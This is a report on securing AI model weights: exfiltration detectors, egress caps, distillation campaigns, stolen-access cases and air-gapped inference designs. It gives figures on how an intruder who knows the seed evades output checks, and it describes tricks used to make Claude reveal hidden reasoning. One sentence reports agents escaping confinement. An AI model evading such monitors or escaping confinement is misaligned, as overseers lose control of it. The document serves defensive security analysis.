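If a system checks answers for months, harmless traffic will eventually set off a simple alarm, even if false flags are rare. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, developed an alarm that combines weak evidence from many answers. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and triggers the alarm at 200. The score rises when answers differ from the trusted copy's in ways that rounding rarely explains, and falls or stays level when they don't.

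The chance of ever raising a false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to be at most 1%, however long the system runs, but only if the prompts, model and software remain like those used to set up the alarm. Operators might have to set it up again if customers change how they use the service or the serving software is updated. They must also do the setup while the servers are known to be uncompromised.

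The researchers used 250 harmless answers from each of four models for the setup and tested the alarm on sequences of 250 more. Against an intruder who could not see the seed, it always sounded, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never sounded on harmless traffic. An intruder who knew the seed was much harder to catch:

| Model | Type | Hidden data, in bits per token | Sequences that set off the alarm |
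|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 0.030 | 0% |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. In the test, the outputs of the two mixtures of experts differed from those of their trusted copies more often than the dense models' outputs did, even when nobody was interfering. This made an intruder's interference harder to detect, which is worrying because many large commercial models are mixtures of experts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

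Sending out a whole model at the rates that escape detection would still be very slow. At four bytes per token, a terabyte of text a day is 250 billion tokens. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder who controlled the entire fleet could send out a little under one gigabyte a day, so a one-terabyte file would take nearly three years. With RAND's tenfold margin for compression, it would take a little over three months, and an intruder might be willing to wait that long.

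The same experiment tested the 2025 scoring rule as an alarm that sounded at the first token in the most suspicious category. It went off for nearly all harmless sequences and completely missed the intruder who could not see the seed. The 2025 paper had left open how to turn its scores into an alarm, so this result is evidence against the simplest version, not against checking in general. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers. Both tested relatively small open models, and the checks may perform differently on the much larger systems that developers most want to protect.

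### Shorter answers and tighter caps

A developer can lower the cap if it compresses the answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, all of which use a small model that need not be secret. Copies of the model on each side of the boundary predict the next token of the answer, so the inner data centre only has to send enough information to correct the prediction, which is almost none when the word is predictable.

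In tests on real chat conversations, this method reduced text to 18% of its size as a list of token numbers. Training the small model further on the conversation's topic lowered this to 9%, or 10% when software had to guess the topic from the prompt. The 10% figure is about 1.5 bits per token, compared with the 0.1 that Greenblatt hoped for. Compression at that rate would still reduce a terabyte of ordinary text to about 47 gigabytes. If outgoing data were capped at that level, a thief who controlled every outgoing bit would need 21 days instead of one to steal a one-terabyte model.

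The user receives exactly the same words, but both copies of the small model must make identical calculations, so the rounding differences that complicate output checking can also make the text impossible to decode. Running a second model for each answer also takes computing power.

A more extreme method sends only ten bits out of the cluster. A weak model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A strong model inside answers them, and the weak model revises its draft. Rinberg and colleagues tried this with two Claude models, Haiku outside and Opus inside, on problems that Opus could solve alone but Haiku could not. Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of these problems on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

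Haiku made much of the improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19% of the problems on a school mathematics test, compared with 23% with help from Opus. On a programming test, the figures were 36% and 38%. On a mathematics competition, Haiku did slightly better without Opus, though the test had only 34 suitable problems. Asking 100 questions instead of ten hardly helped. Opus could also see the correct answers when it replied, which it could not do with a customer's question, and the experiment did not cover open-ended work such as writing or giving advice. A developer could not yet replace a normal service with this method, but ordinary compression looks practical if engineers can solve the rounding problem.

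The gains from compression and output checking do not simply multiply. Checking limits how much an intruder can hide in each token, and compression does not change the number of tokens, so a tighter cap makes little difference to T if checking works. The cap matters most if the intruder also gets past the checks, because it then makes the theft take weeks instead of a day.

### Growing traffic, pictures and logs

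Every calculation so far depends on how much data the service legitimately sends. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes, so a terabyte a day was a reasonable figure for a large developer at the time. Use has grown since then. If traffic grows tenfold and the model stays the same size, stealing the model would take 20 days instead of 200.

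Growth in internal use does not have to raise the cap. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, an invented and generous rate. They would produce six megabytes a second, or about 520 gigabytes a day. Redwood Research proposed placing researchers' machines next to the inference data centre and limiting what could leave the two together. The agents' output would then not count toward the cap unless their work required them to send it elsewhere. The drawbacks are that an intruder could reach the researchers' machines more easily and remote staff would have to work through a low-bandwidth connection.

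Pictures, sound and video are a more serious problem. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers users who receive ten pages of text a day, then adds one image, half an hour of speech and finally video. The table covers 33 million such users and is based on typical file sizes and an assumed half hour of video. As before, f is 0.5% and the model is one terabyte.

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Total per day | Time to steal the weights |
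|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 1 terabyte | 200 days |
| Text and one image | About 1 megabyte | 34 terabytes | 6 days |
| Text, image and half an hour of speech | About 8 megabytes | 270 terabytes | 18 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | About 460 megabytes | 15,000 terabytes | 19 minutes |

The later rows are probably too optimistic, because the researchers tested output checking only on text, and we can't assume it would hold f to 0.5% for video. A developer can avoid most of the problem by having the protected model send only text. A separate, less valuable model outside the boundary can then read the text aloud or turn a written description into a picture. This doesn't work if customers want the most capable model to produce images or speech directly.

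Logs can also require a higher cap than the answers do. A complete record of a conversation includes the prompt, which is often much longer than the answer. If prompts are ten times as long as answers and the developer sends full records to an outside storage service, the outflow is twelve times what it would be for the answers alone, because each record adds the prompt and a second copy of the answer. Backups and crash reports add more, and a crash report that includes a server's memory may contain part of the weights. Most of this data can stay inside the boundary if staff analyse it there, but engineers then have to give up some convenient tools.

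Releasing a new model can also require an exception to the network cap. A developer has to get the weights into each cluster, and every cluster that passes them on over the network needs permission to send a file as large as the whole model. An intruder could try to use that permission. Greenblatt suggested physically carrying the weights to the inference site instead, so that the cap never needs an exemption for a release.

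### Many sites at once

B is the total for all sites because a thief can take a different part of the model from each one. If a developer has 20 sites and each may send out a terabyte a day, a thief who controls them all can send out 20 terabytes a day, which shortens the 200-day theft to ten days. The 2025 paper gives a more extreme example, in which 10,000 servers each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. No single server would send out an unusual amount, so the developer would have to compare traffic across servers to detect the theft.

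Having many sites does not necessarily make theft faster. If the 20 sites share a total of one terabyte a day, each needs a cap of only 50 gigabytes. A thief who controls one site would then need 20 days to take a terabyte, even using the whole cap. But each site needs spare capacity for busy hours and for when another site fails, so the caps will add up to more than the normal traffic.

The larger difficulty is getting every company in the fleet to enforce the limits. A strict cap on the developer's own machines does not protect a copy of the model at a cloud company that has no cap. The developer must also trust the cloud company's measurements, unless it can install its own devices on that company's cables. Under the SL5 draft standard, hardware would enforce the caps, but a cloud company may not want a customer's equipment to control traffic in a shared building.

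### Small secrets and large pockets

Some valuable secrets are too small for any practical cap to stop. One of the tests missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an intruder could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Ideas about how to train a better model can be almost as compact. Customers' private data may also be worth stealing in small amounts.

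A stolen key could defeat the cap on the weights. In the enclave design, the cloud company stores an encrypted copy of the model that the key can decrypt. If a thief can download that copy from a storage system with no egress limit, only the key has to leave the protected servers. The developer therefore needs to apply the cap to encrypted copies too, or make sure the key can never leave the hardware that uses it.

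A cap on outgoing data may not stop an intruder who controls the servers from using the model there without the developer's monitoring. Greenblatt pointed out this risk, although he considered it much less harmful than losing the weights. A cap also does not stop a customer from training another model on the model's answers.

Physical removal gets around the cap completely, since an 865-gigabyte file fits on a portable drive. Greenblatt proposed a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance, where staff work in groups of five to watch each other and guards search everyone who leaves. He still worried that people might drill through the walls, smuggle out storage devices or hide a small robot in the building during construction. But he thought forcing thieves to use such methods would be a big improvement, because they are riskier and harder to carry out from another country.

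### Whether a connected copy is easy to steal

When a model sends out only text, egress limits can mean that an intruder who controls the servers needs months or years to send out the weights, even with the service always online. This makes the argument from deployment much less convincing, because it treats a network connection as a serious weakness in itself. The protection weakens gradually as traffic grows, but the developer can measure the growth and respond with better compression or by keeping more of the work inside the boundary.

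Direct image, speech and video output does more to restore the original claim, because it could reduce the time to hours or minutes, as could a single host without an effective cap. A developer has some control over both, because it can decide which model produces the video and which companies receive the weights, but either choice may lose it customers.

Physical theft supports the claim much less, because someone can carry a disk out of an isolated training cluster too. Inference fleets differ in the number of buildings and whose staff work there. A fleet at 20 sites gives insiders more opportunities than one training cluster does, and a cap on network traffic cannot compensate for that. Isolation has a clearer advantage in protecting small secrets such as keys, because an air gap can stop a remote intruder from sending one out, whereas even a very strict egress limit has to let some data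 through.

The evidence tentatively suggests that a connected copy of the weights is not necessarily easy to steal. The calculations are simple and the experiments are encouraging, but the experiments used small models, and Anthropic has not published the size of its cap. A developer could make the case much stronger by stating S, B and the highest f that its checks would miss, and by letting an outside team with full control of a server try to beat the resulting T.

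## Copying or misusing a model without taking its weights

An egress limit slows anyone trying to send out a model's weights, but many attackers do not need the weights. The developer can suffer three different losses. *Possession* means that someone else holds a copy of the weights. *Unauthorised use* means that someone runs the model without permission to do a job for them, while the weights stay where they are. *Imitation* means that someone trains another model on the first model's answers, usually by distillation, so that it can do the same things.

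| | Possession | Unauthorised use | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | A full private copy | Answers, for as long as access lasts | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| Can the developer end it? | No | Yes, after noticing, though the attacker may come back | It can cut off new answers but cannot take back old ones |
| Does isolated training prevent it? | Only theft from the training cluster | No, once the model is in service | No, once the model is in service |
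| Do egress limits prevent it? | They slow theft over a network | No | No, because the answers are permitted traffic |
| Does restricted inference prevent it? | It helps if fewer machines hold copies | Mostly, unless an approved user's access leaks | Mostly, because few people can question the model |

Someone who steals the weights can use the model without limit and can also imitate it better than any customer could, because the weights give access to the model's full reasoning and to the probability of every possible token. Nobody has publicly shown a way to recover all the weights of a large model by querying it.

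### How distillation works

An outsider can distil a model through an ordinary customer account, much as developers distil their own:

1. The imitator collects prompts in fields where its own model is weak, such as coding.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the *teacher*, and stores the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if it can get it.
3. It discards poor answers, perhaps by running the code or by asking the teacher to grade them.
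4. It trains its own model, the *student*, to predict the stored answers token by token.

In the last step, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −average of log p_student(teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far)

The loss falls as the student gives higher probabilities to the tokens that the teacher chose.

Distillation works well for transferring habits that appear in many answers, such as breaking a problem into steps or deciding when to use a tool. It works less well for knowledge that the prompts seldom bring out, and a small student model may not be able to hold all of the teacher's knowledge. Safeguards also transfer badly. But the student can improve in subjects beyond those in the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distillation from a frontier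 model helped produce dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. The report gives no figures for this effect.

An answer is so much smaller than the weights because it records only the teacher's choices for a single prompt, whereas the weights determine its response to every possible prompt. Rinberg and colleagues put the upper bound at about 17 bits per token, which is enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. In their tests, Claude Opus's average answer ranged from 164 tokens on programming problems to 1,083 on competition mathematics. A 1,000-token answer therefore holds at most:

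1,000 × 17 bits = 17,000 bits, or about 2 kilobytes

About 400 million such answers would take up as much space as DeepSeek's 865-gigabyte file, but a student model can learn a lot from far fewer.

### The campaigns against Claude

Suspicions about this practice go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. The first detailed public figures for Claude came in February 2026, when Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

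Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers. The resellers run large networks of fake accounts on Anthropic's own service and at cloud companies, and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the requests through internet addresses, shared infrastructure and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

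By September, the company was naming seven Chinese developers and giving much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
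| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | None | No count | – |

Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to US senators in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites the complaint's figure of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so the two figures should not be added.

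At its peak, the Alibaba campaign allegedly made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which a customer running several coding agents might also reach. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, at four bytes per token, the campaign would have extracted about 12 gigabytes a day. That would add only about 1% to the traffic of a developer that sends its customers a terabyte a day, so an egress limit tight enough to block the campaign would also block ordinary customers.

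Much of the effort went into obtaining Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally withholds or summarises. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Claude's interface returns a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that customers can continue a conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. An unnamed laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked on a larger scale.

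The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much training data a company obtained. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems, which is unauthorised use rather than imitation. The counts can also miss data, since SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude without having to send those prompts itself.

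### Denials and doubts

The US government has backed the main accusation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

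China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, including by American companies. That is true of the technique, but it does not answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the September figures (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026), and the three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

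Outsiders cannot check the account records behind Anthropic's attributions. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these developers and cites the campaigns to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Chen and Li complain that the American advisory offered no evidence, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that it lists which models each company targeted and how each disguised its requests. Large-scale distillation probably took place, given the specific methods described and the government's support for the claim, but the exact totals and how much it contributed to the Chinese models are much less certain.

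### Outsiders using a restricted model

The clearest public case of unauthorised use in 2026 is the contractor incident involving Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shared the model with a small group of organisations, including Apple and Goldman Sachs (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private chat group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

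According to Bloomberg's account, relayed by Fortune (2026), the group used one member's access as a contractor and guessed the model's online location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had learned of those practices from a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it had used the model continuously since the release and could still reach it when Bloomberg published the story.

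Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. A spokesperson said the breach had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. The company did not publicly confirm every detail Bloomberg reported. Isolating the training cluster would have made no difference, because the group used an approved connection to a finished model. An egress limit would not have helped either. Restricting the release kept the number of users small, but the restriction depended on the contractor's controls.

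Criminals have also used stolen credentials to access Claude models that are on general sale. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company presumably appeared to be the customer throughout. Anthropic found no malicious hacking activity on its Mythos models or on Fable, its strongest model on general sale.

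Even when a developer notices unauthorised use, it may struggle to end it for good. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Some of the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner arrangements that kept no record of their conversations, which made these users harder to find.

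### Do these losses make weight security pointless?

A sceptic can extend the argument from deployment by arguing that a capable attacker who takes the easiest route may not need to copy the weights. A rival can buy the model's answers through fake accounts for the price of the tokens, and a criminal can steal an API key. Neither an air gap around the training cluster nor a perfect egress limit prevents this, so a developer could spend heavily on guarding the weights while rivals get most of their value by buying answers.

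The argument is strongest against a developer that wants to protect its commercial lead and sells its best model to everyone. Lawfare's title suggests that such a developer will struggle to defend itself, and Anthropic's description of replaced accounts and resold conversations somewhat supports that view. Spending money on detecting distillation may protect that developer's lead better than spending it on the last few improvements to its training cluster's security.

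The reply is strong for unauthorised use, because the developer can cancel a stolen key, monitor requests and block dangerous ones. A determined user may return, but has to keep finding new accounts and stay within the limits of the service. In another of Anthropic's cases, filters on its stronger models forced a researcher working on bird flu to rely on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which the company judged capable of only limited help. A thief with the weights would face no filters and could run the strongest model in private for as long as it was useful.

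Revoking access is less effective against imitation, because the imitator keeps the answers already collected and the student model trained on them. The student doesn't preserve the original model's safeguards, so it can be misused in private just as a stolen model can. The main reason to fear theft more than imitation must therefore be that an imitation is weaker or arrives later.

### How much weaker, and how much later

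There is only general public evidence that a distilled model is weaker than the original. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) cites an April 2026 White House memo stating that distillation does not let foreign companies replicate the full performance of American models, but the article gives no measured gap. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Measuring the effect would require training the same student model with and without Claude's answers and comparing both versions with Claude. None of the accused companies has published such a test.

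The quality of the final Chinese models doesn't show how much copying contributed, because their developers also have their own data, engineers and reinforcement learning. A student model could match its teacher on a task for which it was trained on many of the teacher's outputs, such as a common kind of coding, and remain far behind on others. Further training could even make it better than the teacher on some tasks.

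A developer can widen the gap by making its best model harder to imitate. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to another American company's model and the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the evidence on Fable is mixed. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Anthropic has since stopped new customers of Fable 5.1's programming interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for exposing the model's hidden reasoning.

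The delay is easier to estimate. An outside imitator must wait until it can question the model, but after that, collecting answers can be quick. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. At Alibaba's peak rate, an imitator could match the three companies' combined February total of 16 million exchanges in less than six days.

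In the earlier example, the developer releases its model three months after training, and a theft on the last day of training gains a rival six months. Suppose an imitator needs one month after release to collect answers and train the student, which is an invented but plausible figure. The imitator then gains at most two months, and less if the student is weaker than the teacher. Isolated training helps to protect the model during the three months before release, when outsiders have no ordinary way to imitate it but a thief could already take it.

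That period has no fixed end for a model that the developer never releases. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. It might have missed some, and the contractor case shows that outsiders can gain access. But a rival has more need of the weights to copy a model when fewer people can query it, so weight security matters most for the models that developers keep to themselves.

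## Ways to run a model in isolation

Someone who wants to imitate or misuse a model needs a way to question it, while a remote thief needs a route to the machines that hold its weights. A developer can cut back either kind of access by degrees. This table runs from the loosest design to the strictest:

| Design | What comes in | What goes out | Attackers it removes | Attackers who remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
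| Open service on connected clusters | Requests from anyone with an account, software updates, administrators' logins | Answers, logs, backups | None, beyond those whom ordinary defences stop | All the rest |
| Connected service for vetted users only | The same, but requests only from approved users | The same, in smaller amounts | Anonymous customers, including most imitators | Hackers, insiders, anyone with an approved user's login |
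| Weight enclave behind a narrow gateway | Requests in a fixed format, approved software | Answers, up to a cap | Most intruders and employees who control only other machines on the network | Users who misuse the model, people in the building, anyone who breaks the gateway |
| Full isolation, with users inside the boundary | People, checked data on disks | Approved disks, and whatever people remember | Anyone who needs a live connection from outside | Insiders, burglars, suppliers of tampered hardware, authors of poisoned data |

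A developer can combine vetting, which controls who may send a request, with an enclave, which controls what an intruder can reach after breaking in elsewhere on the network. The inner data centre that Greenblatt proposed for upload limits is an enclave that could serve the public, but a developer could also put an enclave behind a service for a few approved customers.

Vetting alone leaves the servers online, so a hacker can still look for a way in. It does give the hacker fewer targets, because a model with a few hundred customers needs fewer copies at fewer sites. It also makes the developer depend on each customer's security, as Anthropic found when outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview.

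An enclave is only as secure as its gateway. If the gateway accepts text in one format and returns text, engineers have a fair chance of checking it thoroughly. File uploads, remote maintenance and debugging tools make the gateway harder to check.

A hacker abroad cannot send commands to a fully isolated machine or receive files from it. Malicious software can still arrive on a disk or USB drive, which is probably how Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, where it damaged centrifuges. Unlike that sabotage, stealing a model's weights also requires getting a very large file back out.

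### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public design for isolated inference is a draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It keeps the weights in enclaves inside an air-gapped network, which staff also use for internal deployment. The enclave rules apply to "covered models", those that pass a capability threshold the developer chooses. Less risky models can run elsewhere on the network.

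Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between the network's sites, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Every terminal and server sits in a *Red Zone*, a space built to rules adapted from those for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. Red Zones generally have no windows, and staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

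Stricter rules apply inside the enclaves:

- Only systems that need the weights directly may run there, such as those for training and inference.
- Those systems run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively.
- Hardware caps the data that leaves.
- Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.
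- Anything too large for the cap, such as a full set of weights, travels on encrypted physical media.

The single-site rule hardly affects inference, because one running copy of a model easily fits in one building. To open a second inference site, staff would carry the weights there on an encrypted disk, and the two sites could then work separately.

Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, although researchers on the surrounding network can send them requests. For the enclaves, the term means only that no path leads to the outside world.

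### A researcher's request, there and back

Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants a covered model to design an experiment on a new training method. Under the draft, the request would go roughly as follows:

1. The researcher leaves any phone outside and enters the Red Zone through a small lobby with interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest of five staff clearances needs a constant escort.
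2. The researcher types the request at a wired terminal. It passes through the encryption devices and travels to the data centre that contains the enclave.
3. The enclave's interface accepts the request. The researcher can question the model this way but cannot copy its files.
4. An accelerator decrypts the request, runs the signed inference program and encrypts the result before the rest of the server can read it.
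5. Software inside the enclave removes the model's private reasoning and sends out only a short experiment plan, which counts towards the cap.
6. A weaker model elsewhere on the air-gapped network turns the plan into code and runs it on a confined machine with few privileges.
7. The researcher reads the results and can send them to the covered model for advice on the next step.

If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token plan, removing the reasoning cuts the outflow that counts toward the cap by 96%. Any system for monitoring the reasoning, like those OpenAI began to require after the attack on Hugging Face, would then have to run inside the enclave, and its code would need testing and signing first.

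The experiment always runs outside the enclave that holds the weights. An agent that escaped from its confined machine, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would reach a network with no internet access and would still be outside the enclave. It could do a lot of damage there, since that network holds the laboratory's research.

Studying the model's inner workings would be much slower than asking it questions. A researcher who wanted to measure something new inside the model would have to write a tool outside the enclave, wait for tests and a signature, and repeat the process to fix any mistake.

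### No public service, and other gaps

The draft contains no provision for serving customers, and its network "contains no publicly accessible system components". A developer that followed it could sell only models it had not designated as covered, and would have to run those on a separate network. Since the developer sets the threshold, it would face commercial pressure to set that threshold just above its best product.

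The draft leaves open several questions that affect inference, including whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can block the rest of the server from accessing their memory, even if an intruder controls that server. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on a protected area of the server's main processor to do this, and the makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

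Even with signed code, an intruder who controls the server might leak the weights by calling approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that nobody intended. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order, or bundling operations into larger units that engineers have verified as a whole. They do not know whether either method is practical for normal workloads. Inference should be the easiest case, because a server repeats much the same sequence for every request.

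The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each developer would set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. If a model's outputs are too large for a useful cap, as a video model's might be, the developer would need some other protection.

Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any long-distance link to a remote office can withstand an attack by a state, however many encryption devices protect it. If none can, it would be hard to justify letting the San Francisco researcher work so far from the data centre. The devices block all traffic when they fail, which is safe but would cut off a whole office. The draft leaves open how to provide backup devices and whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack.

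### RAND's rules for the highest levels

RAND's 2024 report has a different plan for using a model at the highest security levels:

| Level | Where the weights may be | How people may use them | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations | Through checked functions, with their own code on a machine with limited output, or freely on an isolated network | For people's own code, for example under 1% of the weights' size a year |
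| SL4 | Separate "protected setups", each as small as one device or as large as a data centre | Through a simple interface on specialised hardware | For example, 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices inside an SL4 setup | Mostly in person on the isolated network, or through the device's fixed functions | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |

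Isolated inference appears as early as SL3, as a room for researchers who need to run arbitrary code. Guards or other measures would have to keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room, and RAND would limit direct access to 50 people. Everyone else would use a narrower interface. This is cheaper than isolating the whole company because it isolates only the work that needs unrestricted access to the weights.

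The SL4 limit would be very tight for a commercial product. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, enough to send ten pages of text a day to about 4,600 people. A specialist service could work within that limit, but a mass-market one could not unless it had many protected setups, which would raise the total that a thief could send out. RAND offers the 5% only as an example and calls for more research on the right figure. It also suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the SL4 requirements, though a custom arrangement with a cloud company might.

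At SL5, RAND expects training and much of the research to happen on the completely isolated network. It expects public, internal and on-premises production services to run on the sealed devices it proposes. Staff would load the weights into these devices inside the isolated network, and no other storage containing the weights would be allowed to leave. Customers could then use the model over the internet, but no connected machine would hold an ordinary copy of the weights.

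Sealed devices would almost completely answer the argument from deployment, but they do not exist. A large model needs many accelerators at once, so the devices would have to exchange data very quickly without exposing it. The developer would also need a safe way to copy the weights to more devices when demand rose. RAND left both problems unsolved.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid waiting for such a device by bringing the users inside the air gap, which rules out a public service. Their design still needs better chips than those on sale. Both plans also depend on hardware caps. Some experts RAND interviewed thought caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

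### Isolated models that governments already use

Governments have run large models without an internet connection since at least 2024. That May, Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that Microsoft had put a model based on GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive described it as the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet.

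Microsoft spent 18 months on the system and overhauled a supercomputer in Iowa as part of the work. About 10,000 people could in theory get access, but when Manson wrote, the service had been live for less than a week and the intelligence agencies had yet to test and accredit it.

The model was static: it could read users' files but did not learn from them. Microsoft wanted to prevent secrets in one person's question from turning up in an answer to someone else. A static model is also easier to isolate, since its weights do not change and nobody needs to bring in new training data. But it gradually becomes outdated. To update it, staff have to bring in new weights and would presumably have to repeat at least some of the testing.

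A later project at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, took less time. Under an agreement announced on 30 January 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*), OpenAI and Microsoft would install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory (OpenAI, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3.

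Seven months is less than half of Microsoft's 18, but Los Alamos already had a suitable supercomputer, and Microsoft had done this kind of work before. The agreement's loose wording was sensible, because OpenAI released o3 between the announcement and the installation.

Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the model, so its users work at different sites. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that they use Venado to study how plutonium ages. The figure of about 15,000 scientists in OpenAI's announcement covers all the national laboratories, not just the scientists with access to Venado.

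Google also sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can use to run Gemini models on their own premises. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American agencies that work with classified information.

These projects show that a capable model can answer questions, read documents and write code with no internet connection. They provide much less evidence about whether isolation could work for an ordinary product. Microsoft's 10,000 potential users are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT, and they already worked in secure buildings, had security clearances and were used to classified networks. A commercial developer would have to persuade its customers to accept all of those conditions.

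These installations are also weak evidence that isolation keeps weights secret, because Microsoft's main purpose was to protect the government's data. OpenAI was also selling GPT-4 and o3 to ordinary customers over the internet, so a thief who wanted either model did not need to break into a classified network. Each installation added another well-guarded copy of a model and left the existing copies where they were. Claude Gov could be a partial exception, since Anthropic offers it only to government customers, but it belongs to the same family as the Claude models that Anthropic sells to everyone.

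A classified network is not automatically a Security Level 5 (SL5) facility. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, argues that no existing site can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most determined states. Nevo wants the American government to begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not do the first, longest phase of training. These sites would handle sensitive government work, train staff and test security technology before anyone built a full-scale site.

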